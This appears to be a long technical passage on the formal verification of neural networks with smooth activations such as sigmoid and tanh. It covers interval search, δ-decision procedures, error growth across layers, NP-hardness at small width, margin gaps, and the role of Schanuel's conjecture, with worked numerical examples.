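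One can also divide the neurons' ranges instead of the input box. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers*, bound each activation function above and below by step functions. They minimize the resulting lower and upper bounds on the gap between the correct label's score and a competitor's. Let m be the true smallest gap. If m is not zero and every step is narrower than |m|/(2C), where C depends on the weights and slopes, both minimized bounds have the same sign as m, so the verdict is conclusive. (Their error bounds allow steps up to twice as wide.) The guarantee assumes exact minimization, and Li and colleagues warn that practical solvers may not achieve it.

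### What the proof uses

The proof relies on B being compact, which for a region of this kind means closed and bounded. For example, the answer to the query σ(x) ≥ 1 is no on any box, with a positive margin, so the search halts. On the half-line x ≥ 0 the answer is still no, but σ(x) comes arbitrarily close to 1, so there is no margin. Any division of the half-line into finitely many pieces leaves an unbounded piece on which the upper bound of σ is 1, so the search can't discard that piece.

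Leaving out an endpoint causes a similar problem. The query σ(−x) ≥ 1/2 has the answer no on 0 < x ≤ 1, but σ(−x) approaches 1/2 as x approaches 0. Including 0 changes the answer to yes and makes this a boundary query. A closed and bounded box rules out both cases, because a continuous function attains its maximum there.

Convergence also depends on continuity. If a function jumps from 0 to 1, its output interval on any sub-box that spans the jump is at least 1 wide, however small the sub-box is.

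Franek and colleagues need compactness again for formulas that begin with "for all". The grid width that settles the inner formula may depend on the value of the outer variable. Each value has a neighbourhood in which one grid width is enough, and finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover the whole interval because it is compact. The smallest of the corresponding grid widths then works for every value of the outer variable.

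The interval search doesn't need Schanuel's conjecture, because it only approximates exponentials and each of its tests compares two rational numbers. It never has to prove that N(x) equals c, the kind of task for which Macintyre and Wilkie's algorithm needs the conjecture. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) describes the decidability of exact verification with smooth activations such as tanh as resting on "contested hypotheses". The interval search doesn't need those hypotheses because it isn't required to halt when the margin is zero.

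### Two thresholds for one network

The following network has one input and two hidden neurons:

N(x) = σ(4x − 1) − σ(4x − 3), for x in [0, 1]

We can find the maximum of N by substituting s = 4x − 2, which gives N = σ(s + 1) − σ(s − 1), with derivative σ′(s + 1) − σ′(s − 1) with respect to s. The slope σ′ is greatest at 0 and falls off symmetrically on either side. When s is positive, s + 1 is further from 0 than s − 1 is, so the derivative is negative. By symmetry, the derivative is positive when s is negative. The maximum is therefore at s = 0, which is x = 1/2, and its value is σ(1) − σ(−1) = tanh(1/2) ≈ 0.46212.

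The slope with respect to x is 4(σ′(4x − 1) − σ′(4x − 3)). Both values of σ′ are positive and at most 1/4, so the slope is strictly between −1 and 1. This gives a simple enclosure, since every value of N on a piece of width w with midpoint m is within w/2 of N(m).

The query "Can the output reach 0.5?" has a margin of about 0.0379. If n equal pieces cover [0, 1], the upper bound on each piece is at most 0.46212 + 1/(2n), which is below 0.5 once n exceeds 13.2. So 14 equal pieces are enough to prove that the output cannot reach 0.5. Thirteen are too few because the middle piece, with its midpoint at 1/2, has an upper bound of about 0.5006.

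The halving search finishes with only 8 pieces, because it leaves them wide where N is low. These are the four on the left, and the other four are their mirror images:

| Piece | N at the midpoint | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 1/4] | 0.302 | 0.427 |
| [1/4, 3/8] | 0.414 | 0.477 |
| [3/8, 7/16] | 0.450 | 0.481 |
| [7/16, 1/2] | 0.461 | 0.492 |

If the threshold is changed to 0.4622, the answer is still no, but the margin is only about 0.00008. By the same calculation, 1/(2n) must be smaller than this margin, which takes 6,036 equal pieces. The halving search needs 208, and the narrowest, each 1/8192 wide, are clustered around the peak. The margin is more than 450 times smaller than before, while the halving search needs 26 times as many pieces.

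A yes answer can be much quicker. If the threshold is 0.46, the margin is about 0.002, but the first midpoint the search tests, x = 1/2, is a violation.

### A search that never ends

The next query has a margin of zero:

∃x ∈ [0, 1] : tanh(x) − tanh(2x) ≥ 0

Since tanh is increasing, the left side is negative for every positive x. At x = 0 it is exactly 0, so the answer is yes, and 0 is the only violation.

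The search starts with the whole interval, where interval arithmetic gives bounds of −tanh(2) ≈ −0.964 and tanh(1) ≈ 0.762. Neither these bounds nor the midpoint value of about −0.299 settles the query, so the search halves the interval. It eventually discards every piece that doesn't contain 0, but it never discards the piece [0, h] at the left end. The bounds there are −tanh(2h) and tanh(h), one negative and one positive, and the value at the midpoint is negative. Halving this piece leaves [0, h/2], where the same happens.

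However tight the bounds are, any correct interval for the piece [0, h] must contain 0, so the search can't discard the piece. The interval must also contain negative values, so the search can't accept the piece either.

A single exact evaluation settles the query, since tanh(0) = 0. A search that also tested the corners of each sub-box, and treated tanh(0) as exactly 0, would return yes at the first step. Ratschan's example of an unstable query, −x² ≥ 0 on [−1, 1], is true only at the midpoint, so the midpoint test happens to settle it. But halving [0, 1] never produces a corner or midpoint at 1/3, so no such test would find a violation that exists only there.

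The search fails on tanh(x) − tanh(2x) ≥ 0 even though the query belongs to a decidable class. The network has a single hidden layer, and since tanh(x) = 2σ(2x) − 1, the decision procedure for one-layer sigmoid networks covers it. Substituting z = exp(−2x) turns the left side into

−2z(1 − z) / ((1 + z)(1 + z²))

where z ranges from exp(−2) to 1. This fraction is negative when z < 1 and zero when z = 1, so the answer is yes.

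## What does a solver that tolerates a small error guarantee, and at what cost?

The interval search can run forever on a boundary query because it stops only when it finds a proof. A solver that always halts must give a weaker guarantee. In a δ-decision, one of the solver's two answers is exact and the other holds only up to an error δ, a positive rational number that the user chooses. Gao and colleagues proved that an algorithm can make δ-decisions for every formula whose variables range over bounded intervals and whose functions a computer can approximate to any accuracy. This includes queries about sigmoid networks of any depth.

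### Two answers that overlap

The definition uses two altered versions of a formula. The δ-weakening replaces each condition t ≥ 0 with the easier condition t ≥ −δ, and the δ-strengthening replaces it with the harder condition t ≥ δ. Strict inequalities change in the same way, but the intervals for the variables do not change. For example, if a formula is true when a network N reaches the threshold c on a box, its weakening is true when N reaches c − δ, and its strengthening is true when N reaches c + δ.

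A solver based on the weakening gives one of two answers:

- "Unsatisfiable": no input meets the original condition.
- "δ-satisfiable": some input meets the weakened condition.

If the condition describes an unsafe output, an "unsatisfiable" answer proves that the network is safe on the box. A "δ-satisfiable" answer may be a false alarm, because the output may come within δ of the threshold without reaching it.

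A solver based on the strengthening is exact on the other side. Its answer "true" proves that a violation exists, while "δ-false" means only that no output reaches c + δ. If M is the largest output on the box, these are the answers that each solver may give:

| Largest output | Solver using the weakening | Solver using the strengthening |
|---|---|---|
| M ≥ c + δ | δ-satisfiable | true |
| c ≤ M < c + δ | δ-satisfiable | true or δ-false |
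| c − δ ≤ M < c | δ-satisfiable or unsatisfiable | δ-false |
| M < c − δ | unsatisfiable | δ-false |

For example, the network σ(4x − 1) − σ(4x − 3) from the previous section has a largest output of about 0.46212 on [0, 1]. Suppose δ = 0.001 and the solver uses the weakening. For a threshold of 0.5, the solver must answer "unsatisfiable", since the output doesn't reach even the weakened threshold of 0.499. For a threshold of 0.46, it must answer "δ-satisfiable", and a violation exists. For a threshold of 0.4622, no violation exists, but the output reaches the weakened threshold of 0.4612, so the solver may give either answer.

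Tolerating a small error makes the problem easier only because the solver may give either answer when the largest output is in some range around the threshold. Isac and colleagues describe the approximate version of a query as deciding whether the largest output is at least −ε instead of at least 0. Read literally, that is another exact query, with its boundary at −ε. Adding ε to the output bias turns it back into the original form, so moving the threshold alone doesn't make the problem easier.

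### Why finitely many digits are enough

Wurm (2024) points out in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* that, for a sigmoid network, it might be impossible to compute which of two outputs is larger, even for a single given input. A δ-decision never needs such an exact comparison.

The proof by Gao and colleagues first turns the whole formula into a single number, Ratschan's degree of truth, which is built from maxima and minima. For a query with one inequality, this number is M − c. An algorithm can compute it to any accuracy because the maximum or minimum of a computable function over a bounded interval is computable.

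For the version with the strengthening, the algorithm computes an approximation a whose error is less than δ/4, and compares a with δ/2.

- If a ≥ δ/2, the degree of truth is greater than δ/4. It is therefore positive, and the formula is true.
- If a < δ/2, the degree of truth is less than 3δ/4. It is therefore below δ, and the strengthened formula is false.

Deciding whether a number is greater than 0 can take infinitely many digits. But every number is greater than 0 or less than δ, and a rough approximation is enough to find one of these that is true.

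Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, gave a more direct proof for formulas whose only quantifier is "there exists". They write every condition as an equation f = 0, whose weakening is |f| ≤ δ. An inequality g ≥ 0 becomes g − v = 0 with a new unknown v ≥ 0. The algorithm lays a grid over the box, fine enough that every point has a nearby grid point where f differs by less than δ/4. It computes f at every grid point with an error below δ/8 and checks whether the absolute value of the result is below δ/2.

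If some grid point passes, |f| is less than 5δ/8 there, so the weakened equation has a solution. If every grid point fails, |f| is at least 3δ/8 at each of them and therefore more than δ/8 everywhere else, so the original equation has no solution.

Practical solvers avoid the full grid by using interval constraint propagation. They shrink a box by removing parts that can't contain a solution ("pruning"), and split it when pruning makes no more progress. For example, if y = σ(x), x lies in [−6, 6] and y lies in [0.6, 0.9], then applying the inverse of σ to the ends of y's interval shrinks x's interval to about [0.41, 2.20]. The solver returns "unsatisfiable" when no boxes remain, and "δ-satisfiable" when it reaches a non-empty box whose sides are all shorter than some ε that depends on δ. This size limit forces the solver to halt even if it examines the newest box first, an order in which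 a search without a limit can get stuck.

Gao and colleagues proved that the method makes correct δ-decisions exactly when pruning never enlarges a box, never removes a solution, and never keeps a box on which the computed bounds for a function exclude 0. They illustrate the last condition with x² + 1 = 0 on [−1, 1]. A faulty pruning rule that shrinks this interval to the point 1 makes the method answer "δ-satisfiable", although x² + 1 equals 2 there.

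### Trying again with a smaller δ

Unlike a quasi-decision procedure, a δ-decision always halts, but it may leave the exact truth unsettled. Repeated δ-decisions with shrinking δ produce a quasi-decision procedure. For δ = 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, do the following:

1. Run the solver based on the weakening on the query. If it finds the query unsatisfiable, stop and answer no.
2. Run the same solver on the query's negation, "every input in the box keeps N below c". If it finds the negation false, stop and answer yes.

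The procedure stops only when it has an exact answer, so it never returns a wrong one. Its second step amounts to running a strengthening-based solver on the query itself, because weakening a formula's negation is equivalent to negating its strengthening.

If the query has a positive margin μ, then once δ is smaller than μ, M lies outside both ranges where a solver may return either answer, so one of the two runs must return an exact answer. With the threshold of 0.4622, the margin is about 0.00008, and the procedure stops by the 15th round, when δ = 2⁻¹⁴.

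On a boundary query the degree of truth is exactly 0. The approximation a is then less than δ/4 in every round and never reaches δ/2, so the algorithm from the first proof never confirms that the query is true and runs forever.

Gao and colleagues recommend such retries for proving theorems, where an answer that is correct up to δ is not directly useful. Their motivating example is Thomas Hales's project to formally verify his proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. The project requires checking thousands of non-linear inequalities.

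This procedure settles fewer equations than the algorithm of Franek and colleagues. For example, their algorithm confirms that x − 1 = 0 has a solution in [0, 2]. This procedure never confirms it, however often it retries, because the equation has a degree of truth of 0 when written as −|x − 1| ≥ 0. The difference disappears for network queries written by substitution because they contain no equations.

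### How errors grow through the layers

If the query writes the whole network as a single expression, the tolerance δ applies only to the final output. If the query encodes each neuron with its own equation, every neuron's value can differ by up to δ from what its equation gives, and later layers can magnify these errors.

Let eₖ be the largest error in layer k, and let W be the largest sum of absolute weights entering any neuron. The slope of the sigmoid is at most 1/4, so

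eₖ ≤ (W/4) · eₖ₋₁ + δ

with e₀ = 0. With r = W/4, the error after L layers is at most δ · (1 + r + r² + … + rᴸ⁻¹).

For example, consider a chain of five neurons, a₁ = σ(12x − 6), a₂ = σ(12a₁ − 6) and so on, with x in [0, 1/2]. Each neuron increases with its input. At x = 1/2 every neuron's value is exactly 1/2, so this is the largest output. The sigmoid is steepest there, and each layer multiplies small errors by 12/4 = 3. With δ = 0.001, the errors grow as follows:

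| Layer | Bound on the error | Largest value the weakening allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.501 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.504 |
| 3 | 0.013 | 0.513 |
| 4 | 0.040 | 0.540 |
| 5 | 0.121 | 0.619 |

The output cannot reach 0.6, since its true maximum is 0.5. Under this encoding, a solver asked whether it can may still answer "δ-satisfiable", even though the margin of 0.1 is 100 times δ. With two more layers, the weakened formula would allow an output of 0.976, while the true maximum would still be 0.5. If the solver gets the substituted formula instead, it must answer "unsatisfiable".

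Gao and colleagues defend the inexact answer by arguing that a system can hardly count as safe if a tiny perturbation would make it unsafe. This is reasonable when δ is an error in a physical quantity or in the final output, but much less convincing when δ applies to every neuron, because the combined effect on the output may be large.

If the absolute values of the weights entering each neuron add up to at most 2, then r is at most 1/2 and the total error stays below 2δ at any depth. Even when r = 3, each extra layer requires only about half a decimal digit more precision. Isac and colleagues left open how a tolerance on the output relates to a tolerance on every neuron. The inequality above partly resolves this, since it gives how small the tolerance on every neuron must be to guarantee a given tolerance on the output.

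The paper's method for combining conditions causes a different problem. It expresses "a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0" as a single output condition, −ReLU(−a) − ReLU(−b) ≥ 0. The left side is never greater than 0, so every yes answer becomes a boundary case, and retrying with a smaller δ can't confirm it. The expression a − ReLU(a − b) avoids this because it equals the smaller of a and b, so it keeps the original margin.

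### Tolerance does not make the problem easy

Gao and colleagues proved that the δ-decision problem is NP-complete for formulas with only "there exists" quantifiers, bounded variables and functions such as addition, multiplication, exp and sin. The exact problem with sine is undecidable if the variables are unbounded. The grid proof shows that the δ-decision problem is in NP because each grid point has a short description and can be checked quickly, even though there may be exponentially many points.

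The proof of the lower bound encodes Boolean satisfiability, the standard NP-complete problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by choosing true or false for each variable. In one version, x > 0 stands for true and x < −1 for false, and these ranges stay separate for any δ below 1/2. Formulas that alternate between "for all" and "there exists" are harder. If the formula also contains solutions of differential equations, as it may when a network controls a moving vehicle, the problem is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

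The NP bound does not directly cover networks of unlimited depth. It assumes a fixed list of functions, because evaluating nested functions can take time exponential in the depth of nesting. Each layer of a network adds a level of nesting.

Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018) studied networks directly in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*. They concluded that computing a network's smallest and largest outputs on a region, up to an error ε, is NP-complete. Isac and colleagues rely on this result for sigmoid networks, but both parts of the proof, membership in NP and NP-hardness, need some care.

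Ruan and colleagues prove hardness by turning a Boolean formula with n variables into a network with n inputs and two hidden ReLU layers. Each input represents a variable, which is true if the input is positive and false if it is negative. The formula is a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of three literals (variables or their negations) to be true. The second hidden layer has one neuron per clause, which is zero if the clause fails. The final value w is the negative of the smallest clause neuron. If the formula is satisfiable, w is −1 or less for some inputs between −1 and 1. Otherwise w is 0 everywhere. The paper states the criterion as w never reaching 0, which is too strong because any assignment that violates a clause gives 0. The gap of 1 shows that even a rough approximation is hard to compute, but the construction covers only ReLU networks.

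For the upper bound, the method guesses which inputs to change and in what order, then optimizes one input at a time. But these searches are nested, so every evaluation at one level requires a complete search at the next. The number of evaluations therefore multiplies with each input, and guessing the order doesn't prevent this.

### Hardness at width 6

In November 2026, Bournez and colleagues filled both gaps by proving that a tolerant form of verification is NP-complete for sigmoid networks, even if no hidden layer has more than six neurons. The same holds for tanh, GELU, Swish, ELU, softplus and other common activations. The activation must be continuous, not be a polynomial, and have a non-zero derivative at some point where it is continuously differentiable. Both the activation and a bound on its slope must also be efficient to compute.

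The theorem concerns a promise problem, in which an algorithm has to be right only on inputs that meet a stated condition. Let D be the smallest distance between the unsafe region and any output the network can produce. The correct answer is yes if D ≤ δ and no if D > 2δ, and the promise is that one of these holds. A no proves safety, but a yes can be a false alarm because D may be positive.

To show that the problem is in NP, Bournez and colleagues guess an input with a short description, compute the output with an error of at most δ/4, and accept if the result is within 3δ/2 of the unsafe region. If the answer is yes, some input has a computed distance of at most 5δ/4 and passes, and if it is no, every computed distance is more than 7δ/4 and no input passes. If each of T layers magnifies errors by at most a factor of L, an accuracy of δ/(4TLᵀ) per layer is enough. That accuracy takes a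 number of digits roughly proportional to the depth, so the whole check takes polynomial time, and the argument does not depend on the width.

The hardness proof starts from ReLU networks of width 4 that simulate a Turing machine. Their outputs either reach a target region or miss it by a fixed distance, depending on the answer to an NP-complete problem. The proof then replaces each ReLU step with a small network that uses the chosen activation, in which two neurons approximate the ReLU and four carry the current values forward almost unchanged.

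A sigmoid neuron can carry a value because σ is nearly straight around 0. For small h,

4 · (σ(hx) − 1/2) / h ≈ x

With h = 0.01 and x = 1, the error is less than 0.00001. The proof makes all such errors small enough that the output stays within δ/4 of the original, so there is still a gap between the two cases.

In the hard cases, the gap stays the same size as the networks grow, so these cases are not borderline. The interval search always halts on a robust query, but it isn't guaranteed to be fast, even when the margin is large.

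By comparison, Wurm proved that exact robustness checking for ReLU networks is co-NP-complete when input changes are measured by the largest change to any coordinate. Co-NP here corresponds to NP for queries, since a query tests whether a violation exists and a robustness check tests whether there is none. Allowing a small error therefore reduces the difficulty of verifying sigmoid networks to that of verifying ReLU networks exactly.

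### Dimension, slope and margin

The work of the interval search depends on the number of inputs d, the margin μ, and the constant K from the previous section, which bounds how steeply the output can change. Suppose that every input ranges over an interval of length 1. On a sub-box of width w, the computed output interval is about K · w wide, so sub-boxes of width μ/K settle the query. Covering the whole box with them takes about

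(K/μ)ᵈ

sub-boxes. If K = 10 and μ = 0.01, that is a million for two inputs and 10²⁴ for eight. Halving the margin multiplies the number by 2ᵈ, which is 256 for eight inputs.

A search that splits only where necessary needs fewer sub-boxes. Near a smooth peak inside the box, the output at distance r from the peak is roughly M − a · r² for some constant a. If the query's answer is no, a sub-box at that distance can be about (μ + a · r²)/K wide. With one input, the number of sub-boxes is then proportional to 1/√μ instead of 1/μ. For the earlier example with two thresholds, this predicts about 21 times as many sub-boxes for the smaller margin, close to the 26 times that the halving search needed. With d inputs, the number still grows like (1/√μ)ᵈ.

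The two hardness proofs make (K/μ)ᵈ large in different ways. The networks of Ruan and colleagues have a fixed depth, a moderate K and a gap of 1, but their number of inputs grows with the Boolean formula. The networks of Bournez and colleagues have only four inputs and a fixed gap, but their K grows exponentially with depth because each simulated movement of the Turing machine's tape multiplies a value by 4.

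The width-6 theorem shows that making a network narrow doesn't make it easy to verify. Bournez and colleagues draw the broader practical lesson that the computation needed for verification scales with depth and not with width, but this is too strong as a general rule, since the construction of Ruan and colleagues is hard at a fixed depth. A network with few inputs, a moderate K and a clear margin is easy for the interval search, whatever its width or depth. Bournez and colleagues also note that their worst-case analysis doesn't explain how solvers behave on trained networks.

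### Early solvers

Ruan and colleagues' tool DeepGO uses K directly. If the output at a sampled point y is N(y), then the output at x is at least N(y) − K · |x − y|. Combining these bounds from several samples gives a sawtooth-shaped curve below N. The tool repeatedly samples N where this curve is lowest, and stops when the lowest sampled output is within ε of the curve's minimum. For several inputs, it nests one such search inside another.

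With ε = 0.01, DeepGO took between 0.4 and 15.1 seconds on a laptop for each of six networks with two inputs and between 100 and 1,000 neurons. Reluplex, an exact solver for ReLU networks, timed out on four of the six, even on a more powerful machine. DeepGO also analysed digit classifiers with up to 19 layers, but with only 8 of the 196 pixels varying at a time. For one image of a zero, DeepGO calculated that changing the chosen pixels could lower the network's confidence from 99.95% to 74.36% at worst. The limit of 8 pixels fits the formula above, in which the number of inputs is the exponent.

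The guarantee depends on a correct K. Ruan and colleagues' theoretical value for a sigmoid layer is twice as large as necessary because they bound the slope by 1/2 instead of 1/4. Over five sigmoid layers, this makes K 32 times too large. To speed up the search, they suggest estimating K from the slopes between sampled points and multiplying the estimate by a safety factor. They argue that the estimate becomes large enough in the limit. But a search that stops after finitely many samples may have missed a steep stretch, and its bounds may then be wrong.

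General-purpose solvers for real arithmetic instead treat the network as a list of constraints. Gao and colleagues designed one such solver, dReal, around the δ-decision guarantee. Grundt and colleagues used another, iSAT, on sigmoid networks in 2022. At the time, recent tools for networks with non-linear activations had handled between 20 and 300 nodes. Like dReal, iSAT uses interval constraint propagation, and an answer of "unsatisfiable" proves the network safe. Otherwise iSAT often returns only a candidate solution, a small box that might contain a violation and needs further analysis. One simple check is to evaluate the network on an input from that box to enough digits. If the output clearly exceeds the threshold, the violation is real.

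Grundt and colleagues compared three ways to describe a sigmoid neuron to iSAT:

- The compositional encoding writes y = σ(x) as y · (1 + exp(−x)) = 1, using operations that iSAT already supported.
- The dedicated encoding adds a pruning rule for σ itself, which works in both directions between x and y.
- The approximating encoding divides the inputs from −8 to 8 into intervals of length 0.5 and lets y take any value in the range of σ on the interval that contains x.

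The dedicated rule and the compositional rule were both clearly faster than the approximating encoding, and the dedicated rule was at least as fast as the compositional one on every benchmark. The approximating encoding was also the loosest description. It is very loose near 0, where it allows any y between 0.5 and about 0.62 for x between 0 and 0.5. A single neuron can therefore be off by up to 0.12, and later layers can magnify that error.

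NeVer, an older tool that Grundt and colleagues describe, used the same kind of boxes but shrank them whenever a counterexample turned out to be false. Both NeVer and the step method of Li and colleagues need some refinement of this kind. Robust queries can have arbitrarily small margins, so no fixed step width is narrow enough for all of them.

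## What remains when every robust query is decided?

If a program could compute in advance how small a given query's margin can be without being zero, it could use that bound to choose a step width at which to stop the search. Any query still unsettled at that width would be an exact tie. For inequality queries on a box, this bound is the only thing missing to turn quasi-decidability into a full decision procedure.

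The interval search decides every query except those in which the network's largest output M equals the threshold c. The answer to such a query depends only on whether the condition uses ≥ or >, so the hard part is proving that M equals c.

### The smallest non-zero margin

A gap for a query is a positive rational number g such that the margin |M − c| is either zero or at least g. Every query has a gap. If the margin is positive, any smaller positive rational number works, and if it is zero, any positive rational number works. The important question is whether a program can compute a gap from the weights, the box and the threshold.

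Such a program would give a decision procedure:

1. Compute a gap g.
2. Compute an approximation a of M with an error of less than g/4.
3. If |a − c| < g/2, then |M − c| < 3g/4. This is less than the gap, so M = c.
4. Otherwise |M − c| > g/4, and M lies on the same side of c as a.

Conversely, a program that can decide whether M is less than, equal to or greater than c can also compute a gap. If M = c, it outputs 1. Otherwise, it computes digits of M until they separate M from c, then outputs a positive lower bound on the distance between them. Deciding the queries and computing a gap are therefore equivalent problems.

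Separating all three cases means answering both the ≥ query and the > query. If a verifier handles only ≥, it is enough to know some g > 0 such that the maximum M of every safe network is at least g below the threshold c, because the program then only has to distinguish M ≥ c from M ≤ c − g.

If no algorithm could decide every query, some robust queries would also take extremely long to decide. Only finitely many queries have a description of at most n symbols, so there is a smallest non-zero margin among them, g(n). For every computable function f, g(n) would be smaller than 1/f(n) for some n, since otherwise an algorithm could declare a tie whenever it had shown that a margin was below 1/f(n). The interval search would still halt on every robust query, but no computable function of n could bound its running time on these queries. Otherwise, any query still running past the bound would have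 to be a tie, and an algorithm could decide every query.

### Why ReLU networks have a gap

Suppose we fix which neurons are active in a ReLU network with d inputs, k hidden neurons and rational weights. An active neuron's value equals its weighted sum, which must be at least 0. An inactive neuron's value is 0, and its weighted sum must be at most 0. Together with the bounds of the box and the formula for the output, these are linear conditions on m = d + k + 1 unknowns. Any solutions form a polytope, a bounded shape with flat faces, and the output is largest at one of its corners.

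At a corner, m of the conditions hold as equations and determine all the unknowns. Multiplying each condition by a common denominator of its coefficients turns them into integers with absolute values of at most A. By Cramer's rule, each unknown is then a quotient of two determinants. The determinant in the denominator is a sum of m! products of m coefficients each, so its absolute value is at most m! · Aᵐ.

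This holds for every choice of active neurons, so M = p/q for some integers p and q with 0 < q ≤ m! · Aᵐ. If the threshold is c = r/s, then

|M − c| = |ps − rq| / (qs)

The numerator is an integer, so it is 0 or at least 1. The margin is therefore zero or at least 1/(s · m! · Aᵐ). This bound can be extremely small, but writing it down takes only about m · log(mA) digits, plus those of s.

For example, consider this network on [0, 1]:

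N(x) = ReLU(3x − 1) − ReLU(5x − 2)

The output is 0 up to x = 1/3, rises to 1/5 at x = 2/5, and then falls. With a threshold of 1/5, the only violation is at x = 2/5, a point that repeated halving of [0, 1] never produces, so the interval search runs forever. With m = 4, A = 5 and s = 5, the gap is 1/75,000. Once the bounds show that M is less than 1/75,000 away from 1/5, M must equal 1/5, and the answer is yes.

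### No such bound for deeper sigmoid networks

Sigmoid networks with one hidden layer also have a computable gap, because they have a decision procedure. With two or more hidden layers, nobody knows how to compute a gap without assuming a conjecture.

The function σ(σ(x)) on [0, 1] shows where the argument for ReLU breaks down. It increases with x, so its maximum is M = σ(σ(1)) ≈ 0.67504. For a threshold of 0.675, the margin is about 0.00004 and the interval search finishes. To know that it finishes for every rational threshold, one has to know that M is irrational. If M were a rational number r, applying the inverse of σ to both sides would give

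e/(e + 1) = ln(r/(1 − r))

Karimov and colleagues list three classical theorems that Schanuel's conjecture would generalise, and none of them excludes this equation. The theorems cover exponentials of algebraic numbers (Lindemann–Weierstrass), algebraic numbers raised to irrational algebraic powers (Gelfond–Schneider, 1934), and linear relations among logarithms of algebraic numbers (Baker, 1966). Schanuel's conjecture does exclude the equation. Applied to 1 and ln(r/(1 − r)), it implies that e and this logarithm are algebraically independent, and the equation would be an algebraic relation between them.

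Numerical closeness is poor evidence of equality in such problems. D'Aquino and Eterović recall an example by H. L. Montgomery in which two sums of exponentials come arbitrarily close along a sequence of points without being equal at any of them.

### What Schanuel's conjecture adds

A proof can establish a tie that digits cannot. Berarducci and Gallinaro give a short description of the axioms that such proofs need:

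- The usual rules for addition, multiplication and order hold.
- If a formula describes a non-empty set of numbers and the set has an upper bound, it has a least upper bound.
- The exponential function is differentiable and equal to its own derivative, and exp(0) = 1.

The second item stands for infinitely many axioms, one for each formula, but a program can list them all. All the axioms are true of the real numbers.

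The function exp is the only one that equals its own derivative and has the value 1 at x = 0. For a fixed y, exp(x + y)/exp(y) has both properties, so it equals exp(x), which gives exp(x + y) = exp(x) · exp(y). Setting y = −x gives exp(x) · exp(−x) = 1, and a line of algebra then gives σ(x) + σ(−x) = 1. This is a short proof that the answer to the query "Can σ(x) + σ(−x) reach 1?" is yes. The interval search never settles this query, because bounds with finitely many digits always include values slightly below 1.

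Berarducci and Gallinaro proved that if Schanuel's conjecture holds for real numbers, the axioms are complete, meaning that every statement in the language of the real exponential theory has either a proof or a disproof. In that case, an algorithm can decide any query by listing every possible proof and stopping at the first one that proves or disproves it.

A verifier could run this proof search alongside the interval search. If Schanuel's conjecture is true, the proof search settles the boundary queries that the interval search leaves open. If the conjecture is false, the verifier may run forever on some boundary queries, but neither search can return a wrong answer, since proofs from true axioms have true conclusions.

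Suppose there is a tie, M = c, that the axioms don't imply. By Gödel's completeness theorem, some other number system then satisfies all the axioms and has M ≠ c. The axioms prove every bound that the interval search computes, so in that system M and c differ by a nonzero amount smaller than every positive rational number. Berarducci and Gallinaro use Schanuel's conjecture to rule this out. They first treat the exponential function restricted to the interval from −1 to 1. They show that every number system satisfying the corresponding axioms contains a smaller one that has no infinitely small elements and in which the same statements are true as for the real numbers.

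The restricted exponential function is enough for network queries on a box, because the inputs to the neurons stay between some bounds −m and m, and exp(x) = exp(x/m)ᵐ. But a bounded domain doesn't make the number theory easier. Macintyre and Wilkie's weaker statement is that one can compute a gap for the values of exponential expressions at isolated solutions. According to Berarducci and Gallinaro, this statement for the restricted exponential function is equivalent to the same statement for the full one.

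That weaker statement would imply a computable gap for margins, but using it requires more care. Berarducci and Gallinaro note that adding the gaps to the axioms again gives a complete theory, if the gaps are correct. A program that relied on a guessed formula for the gap would declare a tie whenever M and c agreed to enough digits. The program could give wrong answers if the formula were wrong, whereas the proof search could only fail to halt if Schanuel's conjecture were false. Karimov and colleagues describe an atypical algorithm, for statements about whole numbers with addition and the sine function, that depends on Schanuel's conjecture both to halt and to give correct answers.

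### Are boundary queries as hard as Tarski's question?

The hardness proof by Isac and colleagues relies on equalities such as σ(a) = x, so every yes answer in it has a margin of zero.

A standard way of writing statements about exponentials has the same effect. Karimov and colleagues turn each strict inequality F < 0 into an equation F + exp(t) = 0 with a new unknown t, and require the sum of the squares of all the left sides to be zero. Adding a tiny positive constant to this sum leaves the equation with no solution, even if the original statement was true by a wide margin.

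The proof's other special ingredients, NLReLU and unbounded unknowns, are not essential if the network may mix ReLU with tanh neurons. The construction needs products and exponentials, and tanh can supply both:

1. Reciprocals. Add an input β and require tanh(β) = 1/2. If s = tanh(a), the addition formula for tanh gives tanh(a + β) = (2s + 1)/(s + 2) = 2 − 3/(s + 2). So 1/(s + 2) is a linear expression in tanh(a + β), which provides reciprocals of all numbers between 1 and 3.
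2. Squares. For |s| ≤ 1/2, adding two reciprocals gives 1/(2 + s) + 1/(2 − s) = 4/(4 − s²). Twice this sum lies between 2 and 3, so step 1 applies again. Its reciprocal is 1/2 − s²/8, from which s² follows.
3. Products. These follow from st = ((s + t)² − (s − t)²)/4, after scaling s and t down if necessary.
4. Exponentials. These follow from exp(2a) = (1 + tanh(a))/(1 − tanh(a)).

Each intermediate result becomes an extra input with an equation that fixes its value. ReLU neurons turn every equation u = 0 into the inequality −|u| ≥ 0, and the output neuron adds the left sides. The sum is 0 exactly when all the equations hold. Queries about these networks can therefore express any system of equations between polynomials and exponentials whose unknowns lie in a given box.

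A decision procedure for networks with ReLU and tanh neurons on a box, with a single output inequality, would answer Tarski's question by making the real exponential theory decidable. To show this, Isac and colleagues use Macintyre and Wilkie's result that an algorithm can turn any statement about the real numbers with exp(1/(1 + x²)) into an equivalent one of the form "there exist numbers such that …". When a statement and its negation are both rewritten this way, one of the two is true and has a solution in some box. Checking both on boxes of size 1, 2, 3 and so on must therefore eventually produce a yes. In this construction, every query whose answer is yes is a boundary query, while those whose answer is no are robust, and the interval search already decides them.

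For networks with only sigmoid neurons, the construction almost works. Forcing an equality is possible, because

σ(u + 1) − σ(u − 1) − σ(1) + σ(−1) ≥ 0

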